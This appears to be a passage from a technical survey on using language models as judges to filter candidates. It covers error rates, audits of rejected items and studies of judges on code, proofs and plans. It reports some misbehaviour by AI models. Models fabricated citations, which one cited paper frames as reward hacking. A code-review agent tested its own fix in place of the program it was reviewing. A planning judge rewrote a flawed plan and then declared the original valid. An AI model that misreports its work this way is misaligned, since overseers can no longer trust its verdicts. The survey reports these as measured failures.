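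*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that works when different people label different items, as long as each item has at least three human labels. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items, with three human labels for each, and replaces one label per item with the judge's. It then compares agreement among the labels before and after the replacement. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if agreement among the people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement after the replacement may fall to about 0.56.

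Omar and colleagues simulated labellers with known error rates. With 100 items, the test passed 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the labellers, and with 200 items it passed 98%. It passed fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges. The results barely changed when each labeller handled only a few items. About 100 items with three labels each are often enough, although yes-or-no labels require more items. On real datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each.

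Both tests become easier to pass as people disagree more. Omar and colleagues found that a judge giving random answers could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A pass means that the judge is roughly as good as another person from the same group, who may make errors too often for the filter's purpose. It gives no information about T and F separately.

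*Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called SparseAlign for cases where it isn't possible to get even three labels per item. The paper studies old programming languages such as COBOL, for which few experts are available.

### Checking the rejected pile

Many developers learn about errors from what happens to the accepted candidates. If the filter accepts a bad program, the program may crash and someone will report it, but nobody runs a good program that the filter rejects, so that error goes unnoticed. When a developer labels only accepted candidates, every good candidate in the sample is one that the filter accepted, so T appears to be 100%.

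Medical researchers call this verification bias. If doctors send only patients with a positive screening test for a definitive examination, they never discover most of the cases the test missed, so the test looks more sensitive than it is. Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to find relevant documents for a court case. They check for missed documents with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the documents the software discarded.

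A developer can audit a filter in the same way. Suppose the filter accepts 400 of 1,000 candidates and rejects 600. People check 100 randomly chosen rejects and find that 8 are good. That implies about 48 good candidates among the 600 rejects, with a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 90. If 280 of the 400 accepted candidates are good, the pool contained about 328 good candidates and the filter rejected about 48 of them. The false-rejection rate is therefore about 15%, with an interval from about 8% to 24%.

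Each label from the rejected pile stands for six candidates here, so it needs a weight of six. Without these weights, T would come out as 280 out of 288, or 97%, when the better estimate is 85%. F would come out as 120 out of 212, or 57%, when the better estimate is 120 out of 672, or 18%.

The false-rejection rate is the share of good candidates that the filter rejects, which is different from the 8% of rejects that were good. The two can differ greatly when the filter rejects nearly everything. Suppose a filter accepts 200 of 10,000 candidates, including 100 good ones, and an audit finds that 1% of the rejects are good. That 1% is 98 of the 9,800 rejects, so the filter has lost about half of the good candidates. The rejects may also include good candidates even if an audit finds none. If people check 100 rejects and find no good ones, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3%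 of all the rejects are good, which still allows for 18 good candidates out of 600.

If the judge gives scores, the developer can audit more of the rejected candidates just below the threshold, where wrong rejections are probably most common. Some candidates with lower scores still need checking, because if the filter has a systematic fault, such as rejecting every answer in an unusual format, the good candidates it rejects may have very low scores.

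Errors in any group of outputs that nobody rechecks, including the accepted ones, can distort the results. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used software to look up 40,840 citations written by language models. An LLM judge with web search then rechecked the 31,980 that the software had not confirmed, but not the 8,860 that it had marked as real. Skipping the confirmed citations had worked on earlier data but failed on this set. The judge later checked 6,852 citations that the software might have wrongly marked as real. After the correction, the estimated fabrication rate for post-trained models that were asked for citations rose from 57% to 74%.

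### Estimating the share of good candidates

Once a developer has measured T and F, the filter's acceptance rate can show how many candidates in a new pool are good. The first section gave the acceptance rate as A = pT + (1 − p)F. Subtracting F from both sides gives A − F = p(T − F), and therefore

p = (A − F) / (T − F)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. Suppose a filter accepts 40% of the candidates, with T = 0.70 and F = 0.05. Then p = 0.35/0.65, so about 54% of the candidates are good. The filter rejects 30% of the good candidates, which make up 16% of the whole pool and more than a quarter of the rejected candidates.

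The estimate has three sources of error: the sample of candidates that the judge scored, the labels used to measure T, and the labels used to measure F. If the judge scored n candidates and people labelled m₁ good and m₀ bad ones, the standard error of p is approximately

√[A(1 − A)/n + p²T(1 − T)/m₁ + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/m₀] / (T − F)

Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make the interval more reliable when there are few labels. With 1,000 judged candidates and 100 labels of each class, the example gives an interval of about 45% to 64%. Most of that uncertainty comes from T, so extra labels are most useful on good candidates. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten candidates of each class first, then setting the ratio of bad to good labelled candidates to (1/A − 1) × √(F/(1 − T)). In the example, a total of 200 labels would be split into about 124 good candidates and 76 bad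 ones.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3. They varied the true share of good answers from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 trials for each value, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true share close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw acceptance rate almost never contained it, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

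A developer with 200 labels could ignore the judge and count how many of the labelled candidates are good. If the labels come from a random sample of the pool, this gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points in the example, compared with about 9 for the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than counting. If T and 1 − F are equal, both must be above about 85%. Even at 90%, the correction only helps when between 17% and 83% of the candidates are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

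The correction is therefore most useful when the labels come from an earlier pool, because it can remain accurate when the new pool has a different base rate, as long as T and F stay the same. In another simulation by Lee and colleagues, half of the new answers were correct, while the share in the labelled set varied from 25% to 75%. The corrected estimate was right on average across that whole range. Estimates from several other methods, which assume that both sets have the same share of correct answers, were not.

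### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by T − F, so an error in A has a larger effect on the estimate of p as T and F get closer. If A is wrong by 2 percentage points, the estimate is wrong by about 3 points when T − F is 0.65, and by 20 points when it is 0.1. Errors in T and F are magnified in the same way. If T equals F, the filter accepts the same share of good and bad candidates, so its acceptance rate contains no information about how many are good. An estimate below 0 or above 100% is a sign that the measured rates are too imprecise or do not fit the pool.

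Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured T − F for two judges on answers from two generators to exam questions.

| Subject | Judge | T − F on Gemma 3 12B's answers | T − F on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

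In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones than they were with Qwen's. The interval for Mistral Large on Gemma 3's answers, −0.06 to 0.25, includes zero, so a corrected estimate based on those labels would be almost meaningless.

Rates measured on one generator can make a worse generator look better. Suppose that half of generator 1's answers are good, T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, so the filter accepts 55%. Only 40% of generator 2's answers are good, but its mistakes are more convincing, so T is still 0.9 but F is 0.4, and the filter accepts 60%. Applying generator 1's rates to generator 2 gives an estimated share of good answers of p = (0.60 − 0.2)/0.7, or 57%. Generator 2 therefore appears to be 7 points better than generator 1, when it is actually 10 points worse.

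Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in the exam data, where the corrected comparison showed a clear difference in the wrong direction. In simulations where T − F was 0.3 for one generator and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with the same rates gave a worse comparison than not correcting at all.

The safest approach is to label some candidates from each generator. These labels also allow a different method, PPI++, which starts from the share of good candidates in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to whether the judge accepts a larger or smaller share of the whole pool than of the sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment is small and the estimate stays close to the share in the labelled sample. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, even when T − F was small.

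### Testing against a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a generator's failure rate is below some limit, such as 25%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that combines a small set of human labels with a large set of judge verdicts. If the generator's failure rate is over the limit, the test is designed to approve it no more than 5% of the time.

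Suppose T = 0.95 and F = 0.10. If 25% of the outputs are bad, the judge will reject 90% of the bad outputs and 5% of the good ones, which is 26.25% of all outputs. The developer can't approve every generator with a rejection rate below 26.25%, because the measured T and F may be slightly wrong. If they come from 75 good and 25 bad labelled outputs, and the judge has assessed 10,000 outputs, a generator passes the test only if the judge rejects less than about 22% of its outputs. A 22% rejection rate corresponds to an estimated failure rate of about 20%. With the 100 human labels alone, the generator would pass only if fewer than about 18% of the labelled outputs were bad.

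The 5% limit on wrong approvals is approximate, and its error shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate with extremely few labels or very rare failures. The limit also depends on using separate labels to choose the judge, because a developer who tries several judges on the same labels and keeps the best one will tend to overestimate that judge's accuracy.

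In simulations and on datasets of toxic comments and unsafe answers, the test kept wrong approvals near the intended rate. With a good judge, it approved more acceptable generators than a test based on human labels alone, but with a poor judge it could approve fewer. Methods from the same family as PPI++ usually approved more acceptable generators than either test. All of these methods did worse than an ideal version of the test that used the exact values of T and F, so more human labels would have improved the results even with 10,000 verdicts from the judge.

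## How judges err on code, mathematics and other answers

Published measurements of T and F, the shares of good and bad candidates that a judge accepts, don't show one consistent kind of error. Some studies find judges that accept nearly everything, including most of the bad candidates. Others find judges that reject almost every bad candidate but also a quarter or more of the good ones. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was a judge in both kinds of study, so differences between models can't fully explain the split.

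### Lenient judges

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from school exercises. Six models wrote comments to help the students, and human experts marked each comment as valid or invalid. An invalid comment suggested something wrong or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Fourteen models, the newest from 2025, then judged the comments.

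Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid ones, so F was above 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%.

Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so such a judge improves the pool very little. For example, a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments (T) and 75% of invalid ones (F) would keep 888 of 925 valid comments and 56 of 75 invalid ones. Precision would rise from 92.5% to 94%, and the judge would discard 37 valid comments along with 19 invalid ones.

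Judges can also be lenient about programs. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge about 2,700 functions, most of them written by the same models and the rest by people. Test suites determined which functions were correct. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo from 2023, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones. It was stricter on Python, accepting 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. In both languages, the acceptance rate for correct functions (T) was not far above the rate for wrong ones (F), so changing the threshold would not have made it a good filter.

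Crupi and colleagues also read a sample of the eight judges' mistakes. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge had missed a bug. In 32% it lacked information about the surrounding code, and in 27% the description of the task was ambiguous. The most common cause of false rejections, at 33%, was that the judge invented a problem, either by criticising statements that weren't in the function or by saying that a requirement was missing when the code met it. Another 19% came from misreading a statement.

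### Strict judges

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, by Jin and Chen, found the opposite pattern. The paper used three sets of short Python tasks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs), with a correct and a buggy program for each task. Five models released between May 2024 and September 2025 judged, one program at a time, whether it met the written requirement. One prompt required only a yes or no, a second also required an explanation, and a third required an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

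GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict. The rate rose to 59% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and to 73% when it asked for an explanation and a fix. Out of 164 pairs, GPT-4o caught four more buggy programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, and rejected 77 more correct ones. On MBPP, its false-rejection rate rose from 36% to 88%.

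The other models' results changed less predictably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 26% to 36% on HumanEval, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 26% to 34%. Mistral Small 3.1 became more lenient when asked for an explanation, with false rejections falling from 36% to 31% and false acceptances rising from 7% to 15%, but asking for a fix as well made it stricter than before. With the bare question, it also accepted 40% of the buggy QuixBugs programs, so even in this experiment some results were lenient.

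Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason that the judge gave.

| Reason given for rejecting a correct program | Share |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or a step is missing, often with no example of a failure | 48.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the task did not state | 14.1% |
| The program mishandles a boundary, such as using < in place of ≤ | 13.2% |
| The judge misread a stated requirement | 11.7% |
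| All other reasons | 12.8% |

Complaints about style, speed or rounding were rare, so telling a judge to ignore them would probably not help much. The counts cover the reasons the judges wrote, which may differ from what caused their verdicts. Some complaints may also have been right, because some "correct" programs were faulty.

### Newer models and corrected labels

Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and found serious problems with the original labels. The released MBPP tests never ran because they defined their checks without calling the function, so any program that loaded would pass. The 533 "correct" MBPP programs were also copies of only 91 different programs, so one bad label could count against a judge several times.

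One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program labeled correct returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A judge that rejected this program would be right, but the benchmark would count it as a false rejection.

Farrag first removed programs whose labels conflicted with stronger tests. He then looked more closely, mainly at programs the judges had rejected, and found real defects in 79 programs that had passed the first audit. The table shows how the average false-rejection rate changed.

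| Judges and labels | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, audited labels, Java programs added | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, labels corrected after the closer look | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Newer models probably account for much of the drop between the first two rows, but the sampling settings and system prompt changed too. The rates in the last row may be slightly too low, because programs that every judge accepted got less scrutiny and may still contain defects. Those rates are 5.0% and 8.7% if programs that fail only at the limits of a number type count as correct.

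In every row, asking for an explanation and a fix makes judges reject about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many correct programs, but the increase in percentage points shrinks from 19 to 2. The newer models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs with either prompt.

The models still differed a lot. GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5.2% of the correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4%, both on the audited labels with the longest prompt. Farrag tested Claude Opus 5.5 separately, and it rejected 3.8%, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Haiku 5.5.

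A judge that could run code still erred only by rejecting correct programs. Farrag gave the HumanEval programs to a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra that could run Python. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 18% of the 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, but in 168 of these it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Those runs showed whether the fix worked, but not whether the original program failed.

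### Strictness on hardware designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 designs, each with a correct and a buggy version. Most of the bugs are real mistakes by code-writing models, and simulation confirmed every label.

Eleven of the judges accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted 26% of the buggy designs and rejected 41% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 was among the best, rejecting 1.8% of the correct designs, and GPT-4.1, from 2025, was the strictest. GPT-5.4 rejected 29% of the correct designs, so a later release was not always better.

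As with software, judges misapplied the rules of the language and added requirements that were not in the specification. They also rejected valid code because it used a newer dialect.

A judge that rejects most designs will reject most of the buggy ones even if it doesn't understand the bugs, so Mahmud checked the judges' explanations. Across all the judges, 94% of correct rejections came with an explanation that identified the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. Because it rejects designs so readily, its F looks better than its understanding of them would justify.

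### When the model writes the checker

A model can also write a program to check candidates instead of judging each one itself. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 models on 222 tasks, which involved calling software tools, changing the state of a simulated system or repairing code. For each task, the model received the same instructions and environment as a solver and wrote a program that returns "pass" or "fail". Yin and colleagues then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat.

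The checkers were strict, accepting an average of 21% to 70% of the good solutions, depending on the model, and rejecting 79% to 96% of the bad ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, accepting 67% of the good solutions and rejecting 95% of the bad ones. These rates describe the programs the models wrote, so they don't show how often the same models would err if they judged each solution directly.

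For the nine models with detailed records, checkers that rejected everything produced 88–96% of the false rejections. Such a checker has T = 0 and F = 0, so it looks perfect to a developer who tests it only on bad solutions. The average T is also misleading. In further runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the checkers accepted nothing, and the rest caused only about 5–7% of the false rejections. The average T of around two thirds therefore comes largely from checkers that work on some tasks and fail completely on others.

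In one task, an agent had to handle a bank customer's credit-card request. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless lookup that the task allows but the model had left off the checker's list of permitted tools. The model had tested the checker on a solution of its own, but that solution didn't use the lookup, and the model ran out of test runs before it saw a good solution pass.

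Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers in detail. For eight of them, the model had tested only solutions that its mistaken rule happened to allow. For the other eight, no good solution had passed. They chose these cases to explain known failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is.

Accuracy also varied by task type. Averaged over the models, T was 79% for tool calls, 40% for code repairs and 28% for tasks that changed a system's state. State and code tasks often allow many solutions, and a checker has to accept all of them.

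### Mathematics: hard problems and convincing mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how the problem and the generator affect a judge's errors. GPT-4o and 14 open models, from 2024 and 2025, attempted 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions on general knowledge and logic. The same 15 models then judged the solutions without seeing the right answers. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty as the models' average failure rate on it.

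T fell as problems got harder, but F showed no clear trend. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a judge that made a mistake in its own solution could reject a correct answer. On hard problems, the judge had made such a mistake in 39% of the false rejections.

The strength of the generator mainly affected F. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so F rose from 32% to 83%. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so the rise was not simply due to the stronger model getting harder problems. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

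Rates measured on one generator may therefore not hold for another, as Fiedler also found. Accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own problem-solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues found the same effects of difficulty and generator strength with reasoning models and with the larger Qwen3-235B.

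Newer evidence on mathematics judges is mixed. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier models judged proofs well, but it found these models too expensive to use on a large benchmark. The cheaper judges it tried, including Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-oss-120b, either were too inaccurate or favoured solutions from certain models. Iyengar's judges, described in the section on scores, accepted about half of the wrong answers to competition problems.

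A false statement in the problem itself can also mislead judges. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026) called for a proof of a false statement. Some solvers made up algebraic facts to reach it, and nearly every frontier judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. Another problem called for a proof of an "if and only if" statement that holds in only one direction. Judges took marks off solvers who pointed out the error, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave one of them 0.9 as well. A made-up proof and a correct objection can get the same score, and no threshold would separate them. These two cases don't show how often this happens.

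### Policy violations and borderline answers

A judge can also check whether an answer breaks a rule or a policy. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 1,124 questions related to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two of the researchers labelled each answer by whether it upheld or undermined the right in question, and four models then judged the clear cases. The table gives the models' rates when the prompt listed the main principles but included no examples. A good candidate here is an answer that upholds the right.

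| Judge | T | F |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 18% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93% | 21% |
| Fanar, a Qatari model | 99% | 74% |

Few of the bad answers openly rejected human rights. Most used arguments about efficiency, safety or science, for example to support detaining someone who had made threats but committed no violence. Fanar accepted most of these answers. Its safety filter also blocked about a third of the requests, disproportionately those with bad answers, so its F was measured on a different sample from the other judges' rates.

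Raad and colleagues then gave the judges 711 answers that human labellers had called partly aligned, and required a yes-or-no verdict. GPT-4o mini rejected 62% of them, while Fanar accepted 91%. Adding four examples to the prompt made Fanar stricter and GPT-4o mini more lenient, but the judges' order from strictest to most lenient stayed the same. When a pool has many borderline candidates, the choice of judge can therefore determine whether most of them are accepted.

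### Why the findings differ

The table puts the main results side by side. The rates are not directly comparable, because the candidates and the definitions of "good" differ.

| Study | Candidates | Judge | T | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | feedback on programs | most of 14 models | over 96% | typically over 75% |
| Crupi and colleagues | Java functions | GPT-4-turbo | 72% | 50% |
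| Crupi and colleagues | Python functions | GPT-4-turbo | 46% | 35% |
| Jin and Chen | HumanEval programs, yes or no only | GPT-4o | 74% | 2% |
| Jin and Chen | HumanEval programs, explanation and fix | GPT-4o | 27% | 0% |
| Farrag | short programs, yes or no only, corrected labels | six models from 2026 | 96% | 1% |
| Mahmud | circuit designs | GPT-4.1 | 41% | 2% |
| Mahmud | circuit designs | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 4% |

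The contrast between the first row and the results for GPT-4o is the hardest to explain. GPT-4o was one of the 14 judges of student feedback, all of which accepted at least 83.8% of the valid comments and at least 46.5% of the invalid ones. But GPT-4o accepted 74% of the correct HumanEval programs and only 2% of the buggy ones when given the bare question. The share of bad candidates, 7.5% in one study and half in the other, can't explain this directly, because T and F are each calculated within one class and the judge has no information about that share.

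**Planted and natural errors.** Many of the bugs in Jin and Chen's programs were planted deliberately, whereas the invalid comments were models' own mistakes. Planted bugs are easier to catch. Mahmud had both real and planted bugs for 42 circuit designs, and the 12 judges together missed the real ones 28 times and the planted ones 9 times, out of 504 each. GPT-4-turbo caught at least 88% of the bugs that Crupi and colleagues planted in functions it had correctly accepted, but in the main experiment it had accepted half of the wrong Java functions.

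This can explain only part of the gap. Even the real bugs in the circuit designs got past the judges less than 6% of the time, compared with 75% for invalid comments. It also doesn't explain why judges reject correct programs, since the false-rejection rate was nearly the same in both conditions of Mahmud's comparison (22% and 21%).

Both code-review studies found that asking judges for an explanation and a fix makes them stricter on average. This may be because two of the three steps in the longest prompt describe what to do if the program is wrong, which could suggest to the judge that it probably is. Neither study tested this explanation. One way to do so would be to ask for an equally long defence of programs that the judge accepts.

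The order of the verdict and explanation also affects accuracy. In the longest prompt, the judge gives its verdict first, so the explanation can't inform it. In a separate test with three of the weaker judges, Mahmud found that asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average, mostly by reducing false rejections. Telling the judge to trace the circuit step by step didn't help if the verdict still came first. In one such answer, Gemma 4 called a design correct and then explained why it was buggy.

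A prompt can also change the kind of error a judge makes without changing its accuracy much. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared a basic prompt with a long one that gave the judge more context. Accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 96.0%, but the lenient share of errors fell from 81% to 52%. The judge made about 330 lenient and 76 strict errors with the basic prompt, and about 249 lenient and 226 strict errors with the long one.

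**What counts as good.** Jain and colleagues counted a comment as valid even if it was redundant or only suggested a tidier style. That standard is easier to meet than correctness for a program, which must work on every input the task allows, and this may be one reason for the high T. Standards for proofs also vary. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a standard prompt, under which the judge checks whether a solution is logically sound and reaches the right answer, and a strict one, under which the judge must also demand a justification for every non-trivial claim. Rejecting a proof with a small gap may be a mistake under the standard prompt but correct under the strict one.

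**Programs and comments about programs.** One untested explanation is that the same tendency makes a judge strict in one study and lenient in the other. A judge that too readily believes code contains a given fault would reject correct programs, but would also accept comments that wrongly point out a fault. A direct test would give one judge a set of programs, along with true and false bug reports about them, and compare its errors on the programs with its errors on the reports.

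Judges may find text by other models more convincing than text by people. The correct programs in Jin and Chen's study were mostly reference solutions written by people, while models wrote all the student feedback. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, all the human-written Java functions passed their tests, but GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of them. It rejected 28% of all the Java functions that passed.

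But the people had solved every problem, including those too hard for the models, and T tends to fall on hard problems, so difficulty alone could explain the gap. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare people's and models' correct solutions to the same problems.

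## How judges err on plans

A plan is harder to judge than a finished answer because nobody has carried it out yet. The judge has to predict what the world will look like after the first step, check that the second step is then possible, and repeat this for every remaining step. One wrong prediction can spoil every later check. Comparing the plan with a known solution may not show whether it works, since many plans can reach the same goal.

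Blocksworld, a standard test in planning research, is a small example of this problem. A robot hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks and a table, and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. A plan is valid if every move is possible when it is made and the last move leaves the blocks in the goal arrangement.

### Exact checking with VAL

A program can check such a plan exactly if someone has described the task in a formal language. The usual one is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which lists each action's preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what it changes). VAL, a validator from 2004, starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions in turn, updates the state after each action, and checks the goal at the end. If the plan contains an impossible action, VAL reports the first one (*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based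 Planners*, 2026). It doesn't compare the plan with a reference solution, so an unusual but valid plan passes.

VAL accepts every valid plan (T = 1) and no invalid ones (F = 0), provided the formal description is right. If the description leaves out that a truck needs fuel, VAL accepts plans that strand the truck. Researchers rely on VAL even when the planner is a strong language model. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) put every model-written plan through VAL and discarded those that failed.

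Most everyday plans have no formal description, so developers often use language models to judge them. Formal tasks are still useful for studying those judges, because the plan validator VAL can check their verdicts.

### GPT-4 as its own judge

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) describes an early experiment in which GPT-4 wrote plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and judged them in a separate call. If the judge rejected a plan, its criticism went into the prompt for the next attempt. The loop ended when the judge approved a plan or after 15 rounds.

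According to the plan validator VAL, 55 of the 100 final plans were valid. The judge had accepted 92 plans, including 54 of the valid ones and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, for a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 84%. The loop still solved more problems than a single attempt, 55 compared with 40, perhaps just because it allowed more tries. With VAL as the judge, the loop solved 88.

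*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) added three other kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must give connected points different colours. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones. For example, the action "succumb" requires "pain". The last three columns show the percentage of 100 problems solved.

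| Problem | T | F | One attempt | Loop with GPT-4 as judge | Loop with an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 85% | 19% | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 3% | 0.5% | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Game of 24 | 79% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 4% | 7% | 16% | 2% | 37% |

In two of the four domains, the judge rejected nearly everything. In graph colouring, it accepted 5 of 118 correct answers and 25 of 382 wrong ones, so a correct answer was less likely to pass than a wrong one. Changing only the names in Blocksworld cut T from 85% to 3%, which suggests that the judge relied more on familiar words than on the stated rules. Its written criticisms were often wrong about whether an action's preconditions were met.

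The Blocksworld rates may be too favourable. They imply 88 mistakes in 500 verdicts, but Stechly and colleagues report 71.8% accuracy for the same verdicts, which implies 141 mistakes.

### How the stopping rule affects the results

False rejections did more harm because the loop returned its latest answer when the judge accepted nothing in 15 rounds. In graph colouring, 16 of GPT-4's first answers were correct, but a judge with a T of 4% would be expected to accept fewer than one of them. The others went back for revision with criticism that often mentioned nonexistent connections. Later answers tended to be worse, and the loop ended with only 2 correct ones. Returning the first answer after 15 failed rounds would probably have saved some of the correct ones.

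The stopping rule also helps explain why F for Blocksworld was 84% in the first study and 19% in the second. Valmeekam and colleagues counted only the verdict on the final plan for each problem. A false acceptance ends the loop, so it is always counted, but a correct rejection usually leads to another round and is not counted.

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 20% of invalid plans, and the generator produces 15 plans, none of them valid. The chance that the judge rejects all 15 is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. The loop would end in a false acceptance on about 96.5% of such problems, even though the judge assesses 80% of the individual plans correctly. A developer who runs a judge in a loop needs to know the loop's error rate as well as the rate per plan.

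### Step-by-step prompts and newer models

Self-checking worked much better in a later study by Google DeepMind. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used Gemini 1.5 Pro as both planner and judge, with up to ten rounds of criticism. They prompted the judge to work through the same steps as the VAL program in prose, looking up each action's preconditions, checking them and writing out the resulting state.

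| Problem | One attempt | Loop with Gemini as judge | Loop with VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Package deliveries | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Package deliveries, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Robot in a grid of rooms, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

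The judge's mistakes lowered the score by about 2 points on the easier deliveries and 13 on the larger Blocksworld problems, as the difference between the last two columns shows. On the hard grid problems, the gain from self-checking was small enough to be noise.

Much of the improvement came from the prompt. On 1,000 Blocksworld problems, the loop solved 79.5% when the judge had the full instructions. Removing the rules of Blocksworld from the judge's prompt lowered this to 74.4%, and removing the three-part procedure as well lowered it to 64.0%. When the prompt only asked the judge to reason through the plan, the loop solved 57.5%, hardly more than the 56.1% solved on the first attempt.

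Model calls also fell, from about 6,100 to 3,400. Each round took two calls, so the average problem went from about three rounds to fewer than two. The judge with the shortest prompt approved plans sooner, including many bad ones.

Bohnet and colleagues also gave Gemini prompts from the earlier GPT-4 research. With the problems in plain English, self-checking raised the success rate only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With the problems in PDDL and a prompt that asked for reasoning, self-checking raised it from 39.2% to 65.0%. Using a newer model was therefore not enough to make self-checking useful.

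Most of the remaining mistakes were false acceptances, and false rejections were very rare. In one example from the paper, the judge approved a bad plan even though it worked step by step. The plan had twelve moves, and the ninth was impossible because it lifted a block that had another on top. While copying out the plan, the judge changed the fourth move and replaced the last six with two of its own. It then correctly found that this new plan reached the goal, and declared the original correct. Farrag's coding agent made a similar mistake when it tested its own fix instead of the program under review.

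Asking the judge for more votes per plan reduced these errors. With the same eight-example prompt, one verdict per plan gave a success rate of 79.7%, and a majority vote of five gave 84.6%. Two votes did about as well, at 84.5%, because a tie counted as a rejection, so a plan needed both votes to pass.

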